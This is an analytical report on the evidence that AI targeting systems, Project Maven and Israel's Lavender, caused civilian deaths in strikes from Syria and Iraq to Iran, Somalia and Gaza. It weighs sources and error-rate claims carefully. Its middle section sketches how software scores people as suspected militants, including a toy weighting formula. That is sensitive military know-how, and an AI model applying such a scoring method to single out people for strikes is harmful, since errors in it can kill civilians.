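An official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures are claims about capacity from an agency with a stake in the software. More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the Maven Smart System helped to strike them, though Manson points out that AI does not account for the whole number.

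Estimates of Maven's number of users differ widely. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A month into the Iran war, Manson put it at more than 25,000 accounts. Every US combatant command uses the system, and NATO has its own version.

### Maven against the five-part test

There is strong evidence that machine-learning targeting has been used in combat. Maven is an official programme, its detectors are learned models, and American forces have used them in several wars. There is also good evidence that the detectors make errors, from people close to the software and across several years and places. Probasco's interviews support the link between weather and accuracy, although she spoke to the same corps that produced the 2024 comparison.

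These figures don't measure how much recognition errors contribute to deaths, because none of them comes from a strike. The questions about the US missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, concern old coordinates more than misread images. When the software draws a wrong box on an image, people may or may not catch the mistake before it leads to a death. In Manson's account, people once acted at six points in the targeting process. The Maven Smart System takes over at three of them, and at another the person only supervises. An officer described quickly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders hope that a firing unit will make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, Probasco writes, and the corps has run a targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If those 20 shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

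The evidence for why accuracy fell is partial. The drops in the Philippines and Ukraine and the Air Force test are all consistent with the models being given scenes unlike their training images, and the recovery after retraining supports this explanation. No public report includes the images and model versions an engineer would need to confirm it for a particular mistake.

The evidence about Maven is weakest on error rate. The public figures are percentages, given without a count of errors, a count of uses or a definition of error. If the two Bloomberg figures measure the same thing, bad weather at least halved the detectors' score, but the figures support little beyond that comparison. Nobody can work out from them how many of the objects that Maven's detectors flagged on the first day in Iran had the wrong label.

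## Has any strike on civilians been traced to an error by targeting AI?

No public evidence shows that a wrong output by a machine-learning targeting model caused a civilian's death. Journalists have connected Project Maven with three US strikes that reportedly killed civilians (at Barisha in Syria, al-Qaim in Iraq and Minab in Iran) and with a rise in civilian deaths in Somalia. The evidence doesn't establish that a model made a mistake in any of these four cases, though it goes further in some than in others.

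American forces also misidentify people without targeting software, so a mistaken strike alone doesn't show that the software was at fault. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Kraus notes that Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the project had not been delayed, and he blamed Google for the delays. To support that claim, he would need to run the software on the Kabul footage. Anyone who blames Maven for a death likewise needs a saved record of what the software detected or a witness to what was on the screen.

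The US military doesn't always explain its mistakes, even when it admits them. The National's *US says it killed civilian in Syria drone strike last year* (2024) reports that US forces mistook a civilian for an al-Qaeda target in a 2023 strike. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, said it regretted the death but could not share many details because they were classified. Outsiders cannot tell from CENTCOM's statement whether software contributed to the mistake.

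### Barisha: a correct detection

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat home from the olive press where all three worked. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing the two Khaleds. Barakat told the US public radio network NPR that he lost his right arm and that the attack partly disabled his left hand.

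Nobody outside the military knew Maven had a role until Manson's book came out in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, combines Manson's account with Barakat's. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Most US surveillance that night was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

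The evidence that a learned model was in use is stronger here than for any other strike on civilians. But it comes from one journalist's book, and neither of the two articles provides a second witness to what the software did.

The next part of the test, whether the software made an error, is harder to meet. If the software reported only that there was a vehicle, it was right. Shabibi writes that Maven helped the military to recognise "enemy personnel and vehicles", but a detector whose labels are "people" and "vehicles" cannot tell a fighter's car from a farm labourer's. In his account of the raid, the software found a vehicle that people had overlooked. Somebody else had to decide that it was a threat.

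The detection may well have contributed to the deaths of the two civilians at Barisha. If the Americans would otherwise have missed the vehicle, they would probably not have attacked it, which is enough for the detection to count as contributing under the ATSB's definition. So a learned model may have helped cause the deaths without making an error. A detector with higher recall finds more real objects for commanders to make decisions about, and some of those decisions will be wrong. Kraus writes that in another live raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The Maven team could count that as an early success, though it relied on the same ability that picked out the vehicle at Barisha.

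It would help to know what the commander looked at between the detection and the order, and for how long. The officer who described answering Maven's suggestions with "Accept. Accept. Accept." was not talking about this raid, but his account suggests that people may add little checking. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Maven's founding director, also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". The military also presents small teams as an achievement. The head of the geospatial agency said about 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

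Quick approval makes a wrong detection more likely to end in a strike, but it is not evidence that a given detection was wrong. At Barisha, for example, the label "vehicle" would have been correct even if an officer had accepted it without a second look.

The US military does not agree that it harmed civilians there. It rejected Barakat's claim, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

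### Al-Qaim: one death in a wave of strikes

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. They dropped over 125 precision munitions in about half an hour. In the Iraqi city of al-Qaim, a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family.

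That month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Two years later, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, cited her statement alongside the military's admission that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. This appeared to be the first time any military had accepted responsibility for a civilian death in an AI-assisted strike.

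A CENTCOM spokesperson then told the reporters that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

The two statements are compatible, but only if the first means very little, since investigators who cannot find out whether anyone used AI will find no indication of it. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, including those the military released to the New York Times in 2022, and reports that the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Their purpose is to decide whether civilians were harmed. Under the ATSB's rule on wording, CENTCOM should have said only that it did not know.

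Moore's statement doesn't show that computer vision found the parked car, either. She was describing the whole wave, and computer vision may have helped find only some of the 85 targets. Many were fixed sites such as headquarters and supply depots, which intelligence staff might have known about for years. According to Airwars' record of the incident, an unnamed American official told the news site Arabi21 that a few others were "dynamic targets", including drone launch sites, that appeared as the mission began. Software that searches new imagery would be most useful for finding those. No one has said whether the parked car was one of them.

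Even if the car was on the list because Maven had flagged it, the flag might have been correct. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, and US officials said a secondary explosion added to the damage. A bystander can die beside a correctly identified target. The death would count as a failure of learned targeting only if the software mislabelled the car or something in it, or perhaps failed to show a man standing close by. None of the published evidence is about either possibility.

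It was also unclear at first whether al-Rawi was a civilian. Most sources called him one, but a Facebook post listed him among the dead of an Iranian-backed brigade, so Airwars counted him only in its higher estimate. According to Airwars, the US military concluded that two civilian deaths "more likely than not" resulted from the strikes near al-Qaim and near al-Mayadeen in Syria. In 2025, al-Rawi's family received a condolence letter from the Pentagon that did not mention the circumstances of the strike.

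The Airwars article adds that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. Even if reliable, such a figure would only make a Maven error somewhere in the wave of strikes more likely. It would not show that the strike on this car resulted from one, so Airwars was right to phrase its title as a question.

### Minab: an old record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission also gives a total of more than 150, according to the Hindustan Times. Prospect reports that the Iranian government counted at least 168 dead, 110 of them children. The counts may differ because they were made on different dates or used different age limits for children.

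Within a week of the strike on a school in Iran, Reuters reported that US forces were probably responsible, based on an initial military inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Many people suspected AI. In mid-March, Albergotti instead blamed the analysts who compile target lists, in an article in Semafor. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still listed the site as military. Albergotti called this an error that AI "would not be likely to make", because an internet search or a closer look at satellite pictures would have revealed the school.

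His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. Much of what they told him was background on normal practice, not an account of what happened to this target. For example, they said the compound "would have been" on a list of deliberate targets and reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the last day or two.

Bloomberg later reported that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, known as MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone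 began it here.

The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial satellite photographs show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that the school grounds had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Anyone who looked closely at even the old imagery should therefore have been able to recognize the school.

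In September 2026 Bloomberg published officials' accounts of the Pentagon's full investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials had worked on the investigation themselves. They described a series of missed opportunities:

- The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for checking targets.
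- Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.
- The Pentagon had reduced CENTCOM's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.
- Some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

The officials could not explain why staff expected that. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract.

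The March and September accounts agree that the mistake began with a record that people had failed to correct, although headlines made the first seem to blame people and the second AI. The September account adds that other people trusted software to catch the mistake. Its sources were closer to the event, but they are anonymous, and officials may find it convenient to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir has a large contract to protect, so its denial is not strong evidence either. The September articles in the Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express summarise Bloomberg, so they are not additional sources on what investigators found.

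### Stale data and misread images

A detector errs when it mislabels what is in an image, but the reported facts about Minab can be explained without a detector having looked at the school. Staff entered a record of the site into Maven that described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. That description stayed with the target through the reviews that followed, and the missiles hit the place that planners had chosen.

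Training on another 10,000 labelled pictures of schools might make a detector better at recognising them, but it would not correct a record that no detector checks. Linking the analyst's 2019 note to the target database might have saved the school, and that would not have required machine learning.

There is one way a learned model could have failed here as detectors do. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer-vision check, in which software compares satellite images for changes. If someone ran that check on the site and the software missed the new walls, it made a recognition error. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested the check. If no one did, the episode is evidence about the reviewers, not about how well the software works.

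The expectation that Maven would flag old data raises a similar problem. After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. That suggests Maven had no such function on 28 February, or at least not a good one. If nobody had built the check, Maven didn't give a wrong output by failing to do it. The people who assumed the check existed made the mistake, and they could have made the same one with a plain database.

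Maven's ranking of targets is harder to classify. The Minab site was one of many entered into the system, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. If Claude ranked the Minab site, a learned model recommended a school as a target, which on a literal reading is a wrong output by a model used to select targets. But the site's record described it as a Revolutionary Guard naval site, which was a reasonable priority at the start of that war. No one has reported what Claude did with the Minab entry. Manson's account, in which language models speed up the later steps and do not find targets, also fits poorly with the claim that Claude suggested 1,000.

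Minab is good evidence that people rely on targeting software for checks it may not perform, but it is almost no help in predicting how often a machine-learning model will mistake a school for a barracks.

### What the Pentagon has released about Minab

The full report remains secret. CNN's July reporting, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, suggests that investigators had submitted findings to CENTCOM as early as April. It also says that commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that would normally follow a strike of this importance, and that CENTCOM had "locked down" service members' statements to investigators. One of CNN's sources, however, said the review had not been ordered because it could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry.

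CNN had earlier reported that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of speed, and that this led directly to the strike. If so, trust in Maven matters less as a cause, because people had already warned the commanders about the problem they supposedly expected the software to find.

In September the UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding concerns the attacker's duty to check the target, which applies whatever software the attacker uses.

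In mid-October, advisers to the defence secretary were telling staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not come out before the elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also sought its release. The report had not been released by early December 2026.

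Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, one of those demanding the report, said there was "no reason to believe" AI had played any part in choosing targets in Iran, but that she needed to know this "for a fact", according to ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. ABNA24 is an Iranian agency and may have cut the quotation. As quoted, her statement is hard to reconcile with that of CENTCOM's commander, who said AI systems were helping his staff process information in that war, according to The New Indian Express. Gillibrand sits on the Senate armed services panel, so if she is still unsure, the public has little chance of finding out.

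### Somalia: deaths before and after Maven

The Somali evidence concerns a whole campaign. The Pentagon brought Maven to Baledogle, an air base that housed US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's version, gives these counts:

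| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Deaths per strike are the second row divided by the first. Most of the threefold rise in civilian deaths is due to the larger number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the additional strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

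Those 19 deaths are weak evidence for any conclusion about targeting, because the counts are minimums and a single strike can kill many people. If Airwars had missed one strike that killed eight civilians in the earlier period, deaths per strike would have been about 0.52 in both periods. The share of strikes that harmed anyone is a more reliable measure, because one very deadly strike barely changes it. That share also rose, but it still depends on how well people on the ground reported harm in each period.

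The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. The number of strikes and the share that hurt civilians both rose, as would be expected from looser rules even without Maven.

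Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version of Maven. Kraus writes that they later came to use the software with a contractor's help, but no one has published the date. The comparison counts all 153 strikes as "after Maven", although an unknown number took place while the software was not in use.

A link is still possible. Unfamiliar scenery is a poor explanation for the many wrong detections in Somalia, because the first models trained on thousands of hours of footage from there, Shabibi writes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, and Manson writes that the risks of making mistakes there "weren't as high". The software was also meant to increase the number of strikes by finding more targets, and it could have done so. But Barisha suggests that a correct detection can lead to an extra strike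 as easily as a false one.

A better comparison would be between strikes that began with a Maven detection and strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. If that isn't possible, one could look at another country where the rules loosened but Maven arrived later. The Intercept acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

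Both versions of the article say there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to Palantir's spokesperson, who called the company's technology critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

### Where the evidence stops

| | Barisha | Al-Qaim | Minab | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes, from one book | In the wave of strikes; unknown for this one | Maven yes; a learned model's part in this target unknown | In the country; unknown for each strike |
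| Error | None reported | None reported | Old record; no known recognition error | Many wrong detections; none tied to a strike |
| Contribution | Probable, by a correct detection | Unknown | Staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch old data | Cannot be separated from looser rules |
| Mechanism | No error to explain | Unknown | Known for the record, not for any model | Unknown |
| Rate | None | None | None | Deaths per strike only |

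The public has no strike-by-strike record of AI use. People know that Maven helped with the February 2024 wave because one official mentioned it to a reporter, and about Barisha because one or more former insiders talked to Manson. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven has assisted since 2017 is still classified. Reporters cannot get round this with freedom-of-information requests because the programme is exempt.

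CENTCOM's answer about al-Qaim suggests that the military may not have such a record for its own use. If so, its harm assessments could not reveal a model's error even if one had caused the deaths. At most, they would record that a target was misidentified, without recording whether a person or a model had made the mistake.

Harm assessments also start from an allegation that civilians died. Suppose a detector labels a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher, a strike destroys it, and the army lists the driver as a fighter. Unless his family or a group such as Airwars objects, there is no case to investigate. A strike on an empty building after a false detection would not prompt an assessment either. The detector errors that become public will therefore be a small, unrepresentative share of the total, and no one could estimate an error rate from them.

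Better records are possible. The head of the geospatial agency said in 2025 that it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with a detection through to the strike file, an investigator could at least establish within a few minutes that AI had been involved. Recording the time between detection and approval would help show whether anyone had checked the detection.

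A treaty on autonomous weapons might not require any of this. States were meeting at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating one. The Intercept reports that the treaty would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because the definition under discussion includes only systems that both select and strike a target.

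## How reliable are the reports about Lavender?

Project Maven's detectors label objects in images, whereas the best-known reports about Israeli targeting concern software that scores people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The article, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), is based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that began in October 2023. They said the army hardly reviewed the names, although its own check had found that about one in ten was wrong.

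The officers are probably right about how the software worked and right that it made mistakes, but the numbers that made the story famous are much less certain.

### Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and the Gospel

Lavender was meant to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed militants in their family homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff checked each case at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the practice to every member of Hamas's military wing. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B said the army did not know who most of the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

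"Where's Daddy?" helped the army choose when to bomb. Officers entered names from Lavender's lists, and the program alerted them when one of the men entered his family's house. The army then bombed the house, usually at night. These alerts don't require machine learning, since a written rule could raise one whenever a certain phone reaches a certain address. The program may also use children's words to confirm that their father is at home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of a documentary that Abraham co-directed. That would take speech or text processing, or a person listening in.

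The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has publicised this program itself, saying in late 2023 that it helped to find enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties (OPB, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, 2023). The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) writes that the program generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. These accounts describe the program's output but give no error rate. A mistake by the Gospel should be easier to prove than a mistake by Lavender, because neighbours can say what a building was used for.

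### How software can score a person

Abraham's description of the method draws on the officers, a 2021 book and a 2023 lecture. The book, *The Human-Machine Team*, came out under a pen name, and five sources told Abraham that its author was the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. It does not name Lavender, but it includes a short guide to building a "target machine" of the same type. Put together, the method has five steps:

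1. Intelligence staff supply records of people they already believe to be militants. These are the training examples.
2. Engineers describe each person by features, meaning facts that software can compare. The book suggests sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phone every few months and changing address often.
3. A training procedure gives each feature a weight, so that the known militants score highly. Over time the software can also pick up features that nobody chose by hand.
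4. The software applies the weights to records of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.
5. Officers choose a cut-off, and anyone rated above it becomes a possible target.

Lavender's actual formula is secret, but a toy version shows one way such scoring can fail. Suppose everyone starts at −4. A WhatsApp group shared with a militant adds 2, a recent change of phone adds 1.5, and a recent change of address adds 1. A common formula turns the total *t* into a rating:

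rating = 100 / (1 + exp(−t))

A man whose only suspicious feature is a family WhatsApp group that includes a militant cousin has a total of −2 and a rating of 12. If the war drives him from his home and he loses his phone, his total rises to 0.5 and his rating to 62, even though all he has done is flee. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. Features that separated militants from their neighbours in peacetime may stop doing so once the bombing starts.

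The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, calls the method positive-unlabeled learning. He explains it in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with them both. The training data contain some confirmed militants and a great many people whom nobody has classified, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. If the known militants are typical of all militants, one can still estimate who else is a militant:

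P(known militant | record) = c × P(militant | record)

Here c is the share of all militants whom the army already knows. If the army knows a quarter of them, a person whose record gives a 20 per cent chance of being a known militant has an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. The estimate fails if the known militants are unlike the unknown ones. That was a real risk in Gaza because, according to B., the army had not tracked the junior members Lavender was looking for.

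Some of the people used as examples of militants to train Lavender may not have been militants. A source who worked with the team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. He said the team also trained Lavender on data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it was learning what civilian employees' communications look like.

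Militants are also a small minority of the population, so if the software wrongly flagged even one civilian in 100, it would put more than 20,000 civilians on the list.

### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military sent a reply to the Guardian, which had published its own article alongside Abraham's. In the reply, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military says that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

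In its reply, the military concedes that a database exists, that it holds information on members of armed groups, and that analysts use tools of this kind when they look for targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Four days after Abraham's article, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, responded in public. UPI (2024) reported that Israel had defended its use of "Lavender, an artificial intelligence software", but the military disputed that Lavender involves AI.

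The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. He said that the army first used it in May 2021 and had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads with it. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. When the journalist Abraham quotes this line, he adds his own words in brackets to say that this is the threshold at which to attack a target. The colonel went on to say that people make the final decisions.

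The colonel gave the lecture before the war and did not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes. But the lecture shows that the unit already had the kind of software the army later denied using. The army may have stopped using it by April 2024, though that would be odd in the middle of a war. More likely, the denial depends on a narrow meaning of "identifies", in which software that ranks people by likeness doesn't identify anyone because an officer makes the decision.

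The two sides may not contradict each other about human review, because the military describes what its directives require and Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The sources said their review consisted of checking that the marked person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he did this by listening to the person's voice. If the directives required more than this, the officers ignored them or had permission to do so.

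### Counting the witnesses

Much of the coverage that seems to confirm Abraham's report relies on the same six officers. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's article is not a second investigation of their claims. One item in the AI Incident Database still describes the +972 report as "confirmed by the Guardian".

The number of witnesses also varies from claim to claim.

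| Claim | Who made it to Abraham | What the Israeli military says |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates people by their resemblance to known militants | Several of the six | It uses no AI that predicts who is a terrorist |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six | The database is not a list of people it may attack |
| Review took about 20 seconds per name | B., about his own work | Analysts must examine each target independently |
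| About 10 per cent of marked people were errors | B. and others, number not given | Its reply to the Guardian has no figure |
| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian lives for one junior militant | Two of the six, who gave different limits | It assesses each strike individually |

B. is the only source for the 20 seconds, and he was describing his own habits, so the figure is weak evidence of how long the average officer took. He is a better witness than most on the errors, because he defended the software. He said that it had "proven itself" and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Somebody who wanted to protect Lavender would have little reason to invent the 10 per cent error rate.

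More insiders have spoken since. The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, features 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. But it builds on the reporting that +972, Local Call and the Guardian published between 2023 and 2025, according to AP's *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers’ documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (2026). The film-makers also told Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026) that they had published some of the soldiers' accounts before they finished the film. Some of the original six may therefore be among the 24, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

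*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the film-makers say they checked the testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people who knew the systems. If so, the evidence is much broader than six people's memories, though outsiders can't inspect the documents. The military answers that intelligence staff were often involved only in the early stages of planning, so they may have taken a first estimate as final. That is a fair objection to testimony about how many deaths a commander approved, but it has less force against testimony about Lavender, which the army used in those early stages.

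The same article describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the looser rules to an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military now acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm, but says they only determined how senior the approving officer had to be. This evidence supports what Abraham's sources said about civilian casualties and makes them more believable in general, but it is not evidence that Lavender's scores were right or wrong.

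Other works analyse the reports more than they add to them. GRIP credits +972 with revealing Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations", but it judged the quality of the inputs and did not count errors. The interview with Woodcock and Rehak cites journalists' investigations, with a link to +972, for the kinds of data that Lavender uses. Its introduction also says that Lavender detects "people, vehicles and other objects in real time", which would be a job for an image detector, but neither researcher describes Lavender that way.

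### Why 10 per cent of 37,000 is not 3,700 people

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about 90 per cent of them, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons. Later writers treated this result as a fixed property of the software. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, wrote that Lavender "is known to have a 10% error rate", and ThePrint used nearly the same words.

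Taking ten per cent of 37,000, which gives 3,700, is not a sound way to estimate how many people the army targeted by mistake, for several reasons.

The size of the sample is the least serious problem. If the staff checked 400 names and found 40 errors, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. That would mean between about 2,600 and 4,800 errors among 37,000 names. This range accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the sample came from the same list as the 37,000.

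B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number "changed all the time" because it depended on the cut-off. He said that on days when officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, and he described constant pressure for more names. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports an exchange, taken from an Israeli newspaper, that fits this account. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000.

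The cut-off matters. To take invented numbers, suppose the staff drew their sample when the cut-off was 80, and the army later lowered it to 70.

| | Cut-off of 80 | Cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 15,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants | 13,500 | 28,900 |
| Other people | 1,500 | 8,100 |
| Precision | 90% | 78% |

If the staff sampled a shorter list made with a stricter cut-off, their 10 per cent error rate could be accurate for that list, but applying it to 37,000 names would give 3,700 errors even if the true number were 8,100. If they sampled the longest list, 10 per cent would overstate the error rate at stricter settings. Abraham reports neither the cut-off used at the time of the check nor the one that produced the 37,000 names. B. said that when the army defined Hamas membership more broadly, the software brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

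Those police officers raise the question of what counted as an error. Abraham writes in one place that the check measured people's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that 10 per cent of the marked people were not members of Hamas's military wing. A traffic policeman employed by the Hamas government is affiliated with Hamas but is not a member of its military wing. The military said in its reply that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group or someone who takes a direct part in the fighting. If the staff checked only for affiliation, the share of marked people whom the army could not lawfully attack was probably higher than 10 per cent. But a fighter from Palestinian Islamic Jihad might have counted as an error although he was a lawful target.

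The staff also had to decide who was really a militant, and they probably used much of the same intelligence as the software. If the records linked a phone to the wrong man, the staff could easily have made the same mistake.

Finally, not everyone on Lavender's list was struck. OPB reported that Israeli forces had struck about 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, including many buildings and other sites. Even if Lavender had produced all of those targets, they would number fewer than the 37,000 names on its list. The 20-second check was followed by an assessment of how many civilians a strike might kill, which the common version of the story leaves out. B. said that when the limit temporarily dropped to five civilians, attacking became very difficult because he couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. The check on sex also removed women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but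 it could not catch wrongly marked men.

So the number of people the army attacked because of a wrong score could be well below or well above 3,700. The 10 per cent figure describes precision because it is a share of the people Lavender flagged. It does not measure how many militants the software missed.

### From a wrong score to a death

B. also told Abraham about mistakes in which a Hamas target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person in his house with his family. "This happened often," he said, and he blamed Lavender for it. His claim goes further than any published account of Maven.

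An officer who approved strikes said that errors in the targeting system killed civilians. He gave no name or date in that passage, so nobody can trace his account to a particular strike. It is also unclear whether Lavender made the error. In one version, Lavender wrongly rates a civilian highly because he bought a used phone whose records belong to its former owner. In another, Lavender correctly rates a militant, who then gives his phone away, and the tracking software follows the phone to somebody else. The failure in that case is in matching phones to people, which may not involve a learned model.

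B.'s description sounds more like the tracking error. Other sources told Abraham that Lavender had flagged people who were using a militant's old device, so both errors probably happened. The difference matters for the 10 per cent figure, because the tracking error would have counted as a success in a check of whether the marked man belonged to Hamas.

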